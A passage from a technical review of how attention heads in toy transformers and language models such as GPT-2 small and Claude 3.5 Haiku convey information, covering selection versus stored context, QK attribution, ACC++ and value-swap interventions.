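Chan's table shows that Greenspan and Wynroe's task can be solved by adding up a separate contribution from each source token, because the right answer still gets the highest total. The task therefore doesn't require a non-linear function of several source tokens, although they had described it that way. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) credits Viswanathan with the observation that a single head followed by a linear classifier cannot compute exclusive-or, the function in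 Shlegeris's counterexample. A pair task built on exclusive-or would therefore have been a better test of whether models learn to use selection when adding up contributions is not enough.

Chan also objected to the word "superposition". In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024), he reserves it for cases where a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron or head responds to several unrelated things, and he says superposition is only one possible explanation for it.

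A small network that multiplies two numbers illustrates the difference. It can use the identity $4xy = (x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2$, with some neurons approximating the square of the sum and others the square of the difference. Each neuron responds to both $x$ and $y$, so it looks polysemantic. But the network has four neurons for only two inputs, so it has no shortage of dimensions. Someone who expected one neuron for $x$ and another for $y$ would be looking for the wrong algorithm.

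By the strict definition, the pair model is not in superposition either. Ten pairs spread over two heads look like too many rules for too few heads, but they reduce to 16 simple entries in Chan's table, and four signal tokens fit easily into a head with five dimensions. Chan thought that Anthropic's May model had been misread in a similar way, because the researchers kept counting skip-trigrams in a model that doesn't work by adding up skip-trigrams. (A later model, which Anthropic described in January 2024, starts from more attention features than heads and is closer to the strict sense.)

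Toy models without attention have had the same problem. One seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

Wynroe agreed with most of Chan's comment. He had worked out the one-head solution on paper before training anything, he no longer thought that spreading a computation over heads was enough to call it superposition, and he was less impressed by the work in retrospect. But he pointed out that two heads of dimension 4 or more still learned the ranking, although the simpler solution was available. He also noted that two heads of dimension 1 solved the task perfectly, even though they were too small for Chan's table.

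A head of dimension 1 can only write one fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on the token. Two such heads can therefore move the logits only within a plane, where the ten answers have to be separable. Wynroe attributed this success to the ranking as well. That explanation is less certain here than for the larger heads, because the original post reports that models with a head dimension below 3 sometimes split their attention between tokens instead, in ways that Greenspan and Wynroe found hard to interpret.

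It is unclear why the larger heads learn the ranking. Chan suggested that each head can store only an approximation of the full table, so two heads with opposite orders cancel each other's errors. This is plausible for small heads, but the larger heads had five dimensions, and a table with four rows never needs more than four. Unlike Shlegeris's proof, the model shows that ordinary training can produce heads whose output for one token depends on which other tokens their attention rules out, whether or not this is called "superposition".

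### Finding the largest number

In the pair model, the exclusions appear in the OV circuit as answers that a head does not promote, but exclusions can also exist without appearing there. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one head, no MLP and a different random seed. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

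All the models work the same way. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, almost regardless of the destination token, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention weight as the one below it. The OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. When the head attends to 40, the circuit raises the logit of 40 by about 22 relative to the average of the other logits.

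The table of outputs shows that this head copies the number it attends to, so for 40 it writes a copy of 40. A position that gets more than half of the attention must hold the largest number, because a number at least as large elsewhere would get at least as much attention. When 40 gets 99 per cent of the attention, the softmax bound requires every other score to be at least 4.6 lower. Scores change by 1.24 per step, so every other number is 36 or less. The copy of 40 therefore gives the next part of the model the information that nothing larger is present, although nothing about the other numbers went into the value vector.

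The attention is graded, unlike in the pair model. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53 per cent of the weight and the three 39s share 47 per cent. The logit of 40 is the highest by only about 1.5. If copying is equally strong for all numbers, three copies of the next number down will outweigh the maximum unless each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by more than 3. The learned factor of 3.4 is just large enough for inputs of four numbers, and the same head would fail with five.

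Training has also left the head unreliable at copying numbers up to about 6. When it attends to one of them, it may raise another number's logit more. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. In nearly all other inputs, the small numbers get almost no attention, so they have little influence on the training of the OV circuit, like "good" in sentences with "not".

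Gross and colleagues tested how much accuracy they could guarantee using their explanation. Running a model on all 17 million inputs proves its full accuracy. A proof that treats the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path from the last token separately needs about four million times less computation and guarantees an accuracy of 95 per cent on average. Shorter proofs that rely more heavily on the explanation guarantee about 70 per cent or less. These proofs must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, and although the leftover parts of the weights are small, their worst-case effects add up. The models themselves are just as accurate, but the one-sentence explanation does not account for all of their behaviour, even though they have only one head.

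### The name that is not repeated

Researchers often study language models using indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary arrived, John gave the keys to" with "Mary". Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the task to symbols. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and an end marker, where the model has to output the other name. Six names give 60 possible inputs, and the models trained on all of them, so their accuracy measures how well they fit the task, not whether they generalise to new inputs.

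A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. The head attended to both names about equally and copied both. Within a single head, a name contributes the same vector wherever it occurs, apart from an offset that depends only on the position, so the head has no direct way to promote a name at its first occurrence and suppress it at its second.

With two heads, the model got every input right. Head 0 attends about equally to the first two names and promotes both. Head 1's output lies mostly along the difference between the two names, in favour of the correct one. Adhikari calls the heads additive and contrastive. When the model adds their outputs, the repeated name cancels:

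$$(\text{correct} + \text{repeated}) + (\text{correct} - \text{repeated}) = 2 \times \text{correct}.$$

The actual outputs are not this clean, as Adhikari notes, since Head 1's output also has a component along the sum.

On average, Head 1 puts half of its attention on the repeated name's second occurrence and most of the rest on the other name. It seems to know which of the first two names to skip. But in a one-layer model, the scores of the first two names cannot depend on the third. The ratio of their weights is

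$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} = e^{\,s_1 - s_2},$$

and each score depends only on the name, its position and the end marker. For the input "John, Mary, John" and the input "John, Mary, Mary", the ratio must be the same. Head 1 therefore cannot switch from one of these names to the other when the third name changes. The reported pattern must come from averaging over different names.

A ranking of names, like the rankings in the pair model, would produce this average. Suppose Head 1 ranks Mary above John, and any name's second occurrence above its first. If Mary is repeated, the head attends to the second Mary. If John is repeated, it attends to the only Mary. Averaged over all the names, half of the attention would then fall on the second occurrence of the repeated name and half on the name that occurs once, as Adhikari observed. The position that gets the attention would also reveal the answer. If the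 head attends to the third name, the higher-ranked name is the repeated one, so the lower-ranked name is correct. If it attends to one of the first two, the higher-ranked name occurs only once and is correct. Confirming that the model does this would require the attention maps for individual pairs of names.

Position clearly matters to the solution the model learned. When Adhikari trained the same two-head model without positional embeddings, it reached only about 70 per cent accuracy.

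A model with two layers of one head each also solves the task, but it uses context stored by the first layer. At the repeated name, the first layer's head attends differently depending on which name is repeated, and writes the result to that position. The second layer's head then reads that result. Adhikari tested this by subtracting the first layer's output from the inputs to the second head's queries, values or keys. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for queries, 93 for values and 27 for keys.

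The drop for values suggests V-composition, in which stored context affects what a head writes. The size of the drops calls for some caution, though, because an accuracy of 0 or 7 per cent is worse than picking one of the six names at random. The subtraction must therefore push the model towards wrong answers as well as remove information. Activation patching would be a less disruptive test. Still, the two architectures show that the same task can lead a model to rely on selection or on stored context, depending on whether it has an earlier layer to store that context.

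### Computations that no single head performs

In all these models, each head's role can be described in words, at least roughly, but this may not be possible in every model. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) examines transformers trained on sequences that several independent hidden processes generate together. For example, each token might be a coloured note, such as "red high" or "blue low", where one process determines the colour and another the pitch. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the state of each process and update both estimates with each new token.

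According to an earlier paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers trained on independent processes tend to represent each one in its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. They favour this arrangement early in training even when the processes are not quite independent. One might expect the heads to divide up in the same way, with one for colour and one for pitch.

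Each head need not handle exactly one process. The correct update for colour determines only the sum of what all the heads add to the colour subspace, so the heads can split that update in many ways. In the trained models, a head may specialise in one process, combine with other heads to handle one process, or contribute to several, depending on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

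To recover the computation, the paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines attention weights with what the OV circuits do to a given subspace. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose head $h$ gives source $j$ the weight $a^{h}_{ij}$ and multiplies whatever the source's vector holds in the colour subspace by a number $c_h$. The heads together then move colour information from $j$ to $i$ with the strength

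$$\sum_h c_h\, a^{h}_{ij} .$$

Two heads might give a source weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If they multiply its colour by 1 and −1, the effective attention for colour is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If they multiply its pitch by 0.5 and 1.5, the effective attention for pitch is 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.8. Neither total appears in either head's attention map. The paper reports that individual maps can look uninterpretable even when the effective attention matches what theory predicts.

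Anthropic's two-head model from July 2023 fits the same formula. Head 0 multiplies the prediction by 1 and Head 1 by −1, so the effective attention to the current token is $1-w$. This effective attention is close to 1 if the token 0 appeared earlier and close to 0 if it did not. It is easier to interpret than either head's weight because it corresponds directly to the condition in the task.

Information from selection is harder to find in effective attention because the softmax bound applies only to the weights of a single head. Effective attention can be negative or larger than 1, so a value of 0.4 does not by itself limit the scores of other tokens. To work out what a group of heads has ruled out, one has to combine what each head excludes, as the pair model does when its two heads promote only one answer in common.

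### From small models to language models

A toy model can refute a general claim about heads. The max-of-four models show that a head with a pure copying circuit can pass on more than the identity of the token it copies. The pair model shows that training can produce a ranking even when a simpler solution exists. Both results hold regardless of how closely the models resemble a language model.

It is harder to argue in the other direction, from what a toy model does to what a language model probably does. Each toy model trains on a single task, so every head can specialise in it, whereas a head in a language model has to be useful across all kinds of text. Olah's experience with arithmetic suggests how much this difference can matter. Inputs of four to six tokens also make it easy for a head to concentrate its attention. And one-layer models don't show how much a model that also has stored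 context would rely on selection.

Models can learn different solutions to the same toy task. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), some one-layer models with two heads sort numbers by splitting the number range between the heads. In others, one head does the copying, and the second attends to the same tokens but suppresses them slightly, which fine-tunes the first head's output. The researchers could turn the first kind of model into the second by gradually shrinking one head's part of the range, but they could not reverse the change in the same way.

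Larger models also vary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that a language model can have several quite different circuits for one task, each reproducing the model's behaviour on that task with few components. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares training runs that differ only in their random starting weights and finds that heads in the middle layers vary the most, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. So even if one language model contains a toy model's solution, a model from another training run may not.

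Some of the parallels still hold up. Language models also have heads that suppress a repeated name, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows their development in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each finished model, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name. These heads attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53. They take on their role later in training than the heads that copy names. Before that, the models do worse than chance for a while because they favour the repeated name. Adhikari's additive and contrastive heads have similarly divided roles, but the averages of 0.34 and 0.53 could hide rankings like the one the algebra suggests for Adhikari's model, or could reflect divided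 attention.

Greenspan and Wynroe originally meant to study the heads that copy names in this task, but found the task too simple in some respects and too complicated in others. They suggested searching language models for pairs of heads that rank the same tokens in opposite orders. They expected any such pairs to be much less tidy than those in their own model.

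## Observing heads in trained language models

Most heads in the toy models attended to one token at a time, which let them convey information by selection. Many heads in language models spread their attention far more widely. In GPT-2 small, six of the twelve heads in the first layer attend to roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that fall off exponentially with distance. The combined output of these contextual heads helps the rest of the model detect what kind of text it is processing.

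### Contextual heads and the nearly constant denominator

GPT-2 adds a vector for the position to the embedding of the token, and in the first layer a source's vector contains nothing else. For a fixed destination, the score is therefore roughly one number for the token plus one for the position. Softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product. Let $g(t_j)$ be the factor for the token at position $j$, and let $\pi_j$ be the weight that the position would get if all the tokens were identical. Then

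$$a_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\, g(t_j)}{\sum_{k \le i} \pi_k\, g(t_k)} .$$

The denominator is a weighted average of $g$ over the text, and an average over many tokens doesn't vary much. If we treat the tokens as independent draws from the same distribution, the variance of the denominator is $\mathrm{Var}(g)\sum_k \pi_k^2$. For a head that weights $m$ positions equally, the sum is $1/m$, so with 50 positions the denominator's standard deviation is about a seventh of $g$'s.

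Treating words as independent draws works fairly well as an approximation, even though words in real texts are not independent. When the destination is "the", the denominators of most contextual heads depend mainly on the destination's position in the text, and much less on which text it is.

As a result, selection can add little information. In the film example, adding "not" made the denominator about 50 times larger and took nearly all the attention away from "good". In a contextual head, one extra word among 50 hardly changes the denominator, so the weight on "good" depends on the token and its distance and carries almost no information about the other words. The softmax bound also rules out very little, because if "good" has a weight of 2 per cent, another token could still score up to 3.9 higher.

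So the skip-trigram description, which fails in general, is nearly right for these heads if it accounts for distance. The heads carry information about many tokens by attending a little to each one, and the tokens' separate contributions add up. The result resembles a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in a passage but not the order.

Neurons in the first MLP layer use this summary. One responds to British rather than American vocabulary, and another to religious texts. A calculation that assumes a fixed denominator usually predicts correctly whether the religious neuron is active, but the predicted value is often off by about 0.5.

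The approximation is worse for some heads than for others. One contextual head favours keywords and another favours function words such as "the", so their denominators change with the share of keywords in the text. For about the first 50 tokens, the opening marker takes a large share of the attention, so the weights also depend on how much text there has been. Three heads outside the group attend mainly to the previous five tokens and have strong preferences among them. Their denominators vary sharply from one text to the next, and their attention weights can carry much more information about the neighbouring tokens.

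### Absence rules

Some features in GPT-2 small depend on a word being missing. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the outputs of the model's attention heads and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. One feature is active when the current token is "com" and "://" appeared earlier, as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. When this feature is active, it therefore means something like "the end of a web address, with no 'twitter' in it".

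To find such absence rules, the researchers took the source feature that most promotes an output feature and the destination feature that attends most strongly to that source. They then checked whether the same destination attends even more strongly to another source feature that suppresses the output. They found absence rules in more than a quarter of features, even in the first layer. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-trigram also contained its distractor, the token that weakens the feature. For first-layer features, they also added one to four copies of the distractor to the start of matching texts, and the feature became weaker with each copy.

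However, a distractor can weaken a feature in two ways. It takes attention from the token that promotes the feature, and by the researchers' own criterion it also writes something that counts against the feature. Suppose "://" has a weight of 0.9 and contributes 1 per unit of weight. Adding "twitter" takes away 0.6 of that weight and contributes −0.5 per unit, so the total falls from 0.9 to 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Two thirds of the drop comes from lost attention and one third from what "twitter" writes. The mechanism in the film example is lost attention alone, and the prepending test doesn't separate the two effects.

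Friedman and colleagues also found a feature that tends to be stronger when "games" occurs several times. It belongs to one of the six contextual heads, as one would expect, because a head that attends weakly to many tokens can add up the contributions of repeated ones.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In later layers, the vector at a position contains much more than a token and its place, so a table of token scores no longer explains why a head attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues use features instead of tokens, in a method they call QK attribution. An SAE rewrites the vector at position $i$ as

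$$x_i = \sum_m \alpha_m(i)\, d_m + b + r_i ,$$

where $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $\alpha_m(i)$ is how active the feature is at that position, $b$ is a constant bias and $r_i$ is the error that the SAE leaves. Substituting this for both the destination and the source gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m(i)\,\alpha_n(j)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } r\Big).$$

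The score is now a sum of products, each pairing one feature at the destination with one at the source. The factor $d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n$ comes from the model's weights and is the same in every text. If it is 0.5 for a pair of features with activations of 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the sum in brackets. A researcher can sort the products by size to see which feature pairs made the score high. Friedman and colleagues start from the same expansion to find their rules.

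For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sue". Two matches raise the attention score of the earlier "Sue". A feature for "Mary" at the destination pairs with a feature for "token after 'Mary'" at the source, and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle pairs with its counterpart at the source. The "Mary" feature hardly interacts with the aunt-or-uncle feature. Both matches rely on stored context, since the token "Sue" alone doesn't indicate that it follows "Mary" or belongs to an aunt's name.

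### A multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". An earlier version of their method had traced the answer to the letter "B" in the list, which is true but doesn't explain why the model picked "B" over "A" or "C".

The hypothesis about the steps in between was that early heads copy the letter "B" onto the position of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature also becomes active. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, a head would attend to "1945" because of that feature and copy the stored "B". Later heads would then use this "B" to attend to the letter itself.

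QK attribution supports the claim about where the head attends. In a fairly small set of heads, the "correct answer" feature at the source raised the attention score by interacting with the constant bias at the destination, which gives these heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. It also interacted with a feature that is active when a multiple-choice answer is due, which strengthens this tendency.

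The researchers tested this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. They weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys of the tokens for option B, either alone or while strengthening it in the keys for option A or C. The model's answer changed, and they took this as validating the mechanism.

These experiments are good evidence that stored context directs the heads, but weaker evidence that the letter is stored at "1945". Steering the keys changes where a head attends but doesn't test what information it takes from there. The steered stretch also ran from one option's text to the start of the next option's text, so it included the next option's letter. Changing only the value vectors would test the copied letter directly. The researchers also couldn't work out how the "correct answer" feature arises, because the SAE's errors obscured the feature's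 inputs from other positions.

### The same vector at "banana"

Another of their examples is close to a controlled experiment. The researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question, whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then repeated it with "red". The two prompts are identical up to the colour. Because a position can only receive information from earlier positions, the vector at "banana" must be the same in both prompts, and so must the value vector that any given head computes from it.

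The difference comes from which heads attend to "banana". Some heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attend to it from "yellow" and write features for plausible properties. A different set, the discordance heads, attend to it from "red" and write features for statements that don't fit. The pair of banana and yellow features raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and the pair of banana and red features does the reverse.

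To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one at the destination, changing only the input to these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of one of these heads could also reverse the answer. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently without the model first computing the sum.

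The attention weight here carries information that the value vector does not contain, namely whether the colour fits. This information concerns the match between destination and source, not the tokens that the head passed over, so it isn't quite information from selection in the sense of the film example. But it does show a large model turning the outcome of a comparison into an attention weight and using that weight to answer a question.

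### What a score leaves out

QK attribution explains the score at each source position separately, but not how the score at one position affects the attention weight at another. In the film example, "good" has the same score with or without "not", so its list of terms is the same in both sentences, even though its attention weight differs. The list for "not" explains the difference, but a researcher has to know to look at it.

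Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method gives the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they cannot automatically find the ones that matter for the competition and rely on manual inspection.

A partial remedy is to show all the positions side by side. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) does this for heads in the open-weight models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The prompts list nine objects, each in its own box, and then ask which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's identity or by its place in the list. For each cue, the researchers compared the keys of matching and non-matching boxes and extracted the few directions that distinguished them. They then used these directions to split every token's score into a part for identity, a part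 for order and a remainder.

In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another. Such errors are easy to miss after softmax. When the researchers swapped both parts between the keys of the right box and a wrong one, most, but not all, of the attention moved to the wrong box. The method also requires knowing in advance which features to look for.

### Measuring a score against the others

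Attention-causal communication, or ACC, builds the comparison with other positions into the measure itself. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, wanted to find what earlier layers had written that made a head attend to a particular token. Softmax weights don't split into a sum of contributions, so they needed a substitute that does. The poster for the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as a token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens:

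$$\rho_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} s_{ik} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of positions the head can read. Relative attention is linear in the scores, so one can divide it among earlier heads and layers. It is also positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of the attention. In that case $e^{s_{ij}}$ is greater than the average of the other exponentials, which is never less than the exponential of the average of the other scores.

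The reverse does not hold, because a token can have high relative attention and still get little of the weight. "The film was not good, so" has seven tokens, counting the comma. Suppose "not" scores 8, "good" scores 4 and the rest score 0. The relative attention to "good" is its score minus the average of the other six, 4 − 8/6, or about 2.7. Yet "good" gets only 2 per cent of the weight, when an equal share would be 14 per cent. Without "not", its relative attention would be 4. A single strong competitor can take nearly all the attention while barely changing the average, and information from selection often depends on such a competitor.

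The successor method, ACC++, works with the actual attention weight. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, first split the scores into many small contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction that the head's QK circuit reads. They then imagine raising all the scores gradually from zero to their actual values. Suppose contribution $c$ adds $C_{cj}$ to the score of source $j$. At each stage, its effect on the weight $a_{ij}$ is proportional to

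$$a_{ij}\Big(C_{cj} - \sum_k a_{ik}\, C_{ck}\Big),$$

and integrating this over all the stages gives the credit for that contribution. Like relative attention, the expression subtracts an average over positions. But each position now counts in proportion to its attention, so "not" dominates the average as soon as it dominates the head. Over all contributions, the credits add up to the token's weight minus an equal share. For "good", the total is about +75 percentage points without "not" and −12 with it, so the sign is now right.

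ACC++ then removes contributions, starting with the most important, until the attention weight falls below about twice an equal share. The removed contributions are taken as the explanation for that weight. The researchers repeat this for the components that wrote those contributions, tracing a circuit back through the model using a single run on a single text.

These circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. On the task of naming the person who is not repeated, the average circuit shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to dropping the linear substitute, which had brought in components that made no real difference to the attention.

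They also had a language model describe what each contribution responds to. The descriptions passed a statistical test for 63 per cent of contributions in GPT-2 small but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. One circuit they describe completes the text "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair", and a later head attends to "Kelly" because of this mark and copies the name. When the right answer is the first of the two names, the same head relies on more general signs of repeated structure. The mark on "Kelly" is stored context because it depends on the preceding "Jack and".

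ACC++ correctly accounts for the competitors in a text, but it cannot trace the effect of a competitor's absence. In "The film was good, so", the absence of "not" is why "good" gets the attention, but the circuit contains no connection for "not" because no component has written anything about it. Finding this effect requires comparing the text with one that contains "not", or knowing the scores of words that don't occur.

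### The item that does not belong

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that displays a head's attention over many texts and splits individual scores into pairs of features. They used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of them, in the middle layers, attends mostly between names of places and people, in a pattern that at first made little sense. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for.

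In sentences written to test it, the head tended to attend to the item that did not fit. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attends to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. The researchers then generated 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in a certain country, when only four are. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

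The explanation is in the queries and keys. The researchers subtracted the average over all countries from each country's query vector and the average over all cities from each city's key vector, then measured the cosine similarity between the results. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's QK circuit turns a positive similarity into a negative one. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

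This case shows selection. The country's query has almost no similarity to the foreign city (+0.01), which gets the attention because the head lowers the scores of the other four cities. If each of those scores 3 lower than the foreign city, the foreign city gets 83 per cent of the attention paid to the five. If a fifth domestic city replaced it, each would get 20 per cent. Strong attention to one city therefore indicates that the others belong to the country and this one does not.

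Attribution for a single position would also explain this case badly. The terms for the foreign city would show little interaction between city and country, because the important terms are negative and belong to the other four cities. Luger and colleagues found the pattern by writing test sentences and comparing queries with keys across many countries.

The head is in the middle of the model, so the vector at a city's name holds more than the token's embedding. Earlier layers may have added the city's country, but they can derive that from the name alone, so it isn't information stored from the surrounding text. Same-set suppression is only part of what the head does. In some ordinary texts, some of its strongest attention has nothing to do with places, and in others it attends between places in the same region when there is no odd one out.

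### Zambia at the word "a"

One ordinary text describes a trip to Zambia and mentions only one other country, Ivory Coast. In this text, the head attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Although "a" has no connection with countries, the pair of features that contributed most to the score was one for Ivory Coast at the destination, "Ivory", and one for Zambia at the source, "a".

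When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Using "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, gave 0.10, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The head thus distinguishes Zambia from most other countries, but 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so something more specific to Ivory Coast must also affect the attention.

An earlier head had written the Zambia features. The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The researchers looked for heads that attend from "a" back to this name, and found one that writes exactly the Zambia features that the later head's keys respond to.

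This is a particularly clear example of stored context. The earlier head's contribution makes "a" a marker for a text about Zambia. Nobody could tell from the tokens alone why the later head attends to it. Like the marking on "Sally", the Zambia features are evidence of K-composition but not of V-composition.

Selection and the use of stored context can thus occur in the same head. In the 185 sentences, the head compares cities using information from their names, and in the text about Zambia it compares a country with information that an earlier head stored at another position. The rule is roughly the same in both cases, but only the information about the cities can be read directly from the tokens.

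### Attending by context, copying the token

Another of the four heads shows K-composition with no sign of V-composition. It is an induction head, a type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In a poem, this head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The destination feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the source feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. A line break has no sound, so the information about sound must be context stored at that position. Yet the head's output promotes another line break, as one would expect from any line break, and nothing about the rhyme, as far as Luger and colleagues report.

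The head that answers multiple-choice questions seems to do more than that. None of the texts where it is most active are multiple-choice questions, and it is also active in code that classifies sentiment and in dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues found that in all of these texts, the head attends to a position that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copies the content stored there. The different features that mark a position as relevant are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head can treat them alike. If this description is right, stored context affects both where the head attends and what it writes. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced.

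The remaining head, in an early layer, attends from one line break to the previous one, between the parts of long words, and between the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". These three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Attributions suggest a simple rule that should cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated.

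### Whether the model uses the information

An attention pattern may imply that four cities belong to a country, and a vector at "a" may contain information about Zambia, without the model using either. Luger and colleagues' evidence about the head that attends to the odd one out concerns its queries and keys. They did not trace what the head writes at the country's name or check whether any later layer depends on it.

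Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they read attention from the weights of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split the weight matrices into many simple parts and wrote each attention score as a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. One pair increases attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks in almost every head of a layer. This could help the model close brackets, continue a list or keep track of quotation marks. But they note that understanding why the model moves this information would require knowing how later layers use the values.

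Another pair makes heads attend to the previous token. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. But the heads' OV circuits mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak, but it suggests that heads with similar attention patterns can move different information from the same token.

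Even disabling a single head and watching the output can miss information that the model normally uses, because other heads may make up for the loss. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to steer between 3 and 10 per cent of all its heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one starts. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

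## Interventions on what the attended position holds

The Zambia features at the word "a" and the "correct answer" feature at "1945" were evidence that stored context affects where a head attends. To test whether it also affects what the head writes, a researcher has to change the value vector while holding the attention weights fixed.

### Swapping the value and leaving the key alone

In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the second "John" repeats an earlier name. Changing the first "John" to "Paul" removes this repetition but leaves the second "John" with the same embedding and position. In GPT-2 small, inhibition heads at the final "to" attend to the second "John" and write a signal that makes later heads less likely to copy the name. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) explain in *Every Component is a Lookup* that prompts with three different names are a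 standard control for this task because they remove the repetition.

Suppose that an inhibition head gives the later "John" a weight of 0.8 in the first prompt and 0.5 in the second. Per unit of weight, the value vector there contributes 5 units of the signal in the first prompt and 1 in the second. If no other position contributes, the possible runs are:

| Run | Weight on "John" | Signal per unit of weight | Signal written |
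|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First prompt, value from the second | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| First prompt, key from the second | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The value swap removes most of the signal although the head attends exactly as before, so the value vector at "John" must have held information about the earlier text. The key swap also weakens the signal, but only because the head attends less to "John"; the value vector it reads there is unchanged. Replacing the whole residual-stream vector at "John" would change both the key and the value, so the result would not show which one mattered.

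The two effects do not add up to the total difference, because a head multiplies weights by values. With $a$ and $v$ for the first prompt and $a'$ and $v'$ for the second,

$$a'v' - av = a(v'-v) + (a'-a)v + (a'-a)(v'-v).$$

Here the total is −3.5, made up of −3.2 from the value, −1.5 from the weight and +1.2 from the two together.

First-layer heads can be used to check the method, because they have no stored context to read, so the swap should change nothing. In later layers, the swap can reveal only context that differs between the prompts. If the vector at "John" also encodes that the name begins a sentence, it does so in both prompts, so the swap doesn't change that information.

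GPT-2 small marks repeated names. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) multiplies the weight matrices of earlier and later heads and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the originals, to find which heads read what others write. The results were mostly noise for whole matrices but became clear once the researchers split each matrix into its simplest parts. A head in layer 3 that detects repeated names writes into just two of the model's 768 dimensions, and an inhibition head in layer 7 reads from these dimensions through its value vectors. Adding or removing this signal at the positions of the first two names could change which name the model avoided.

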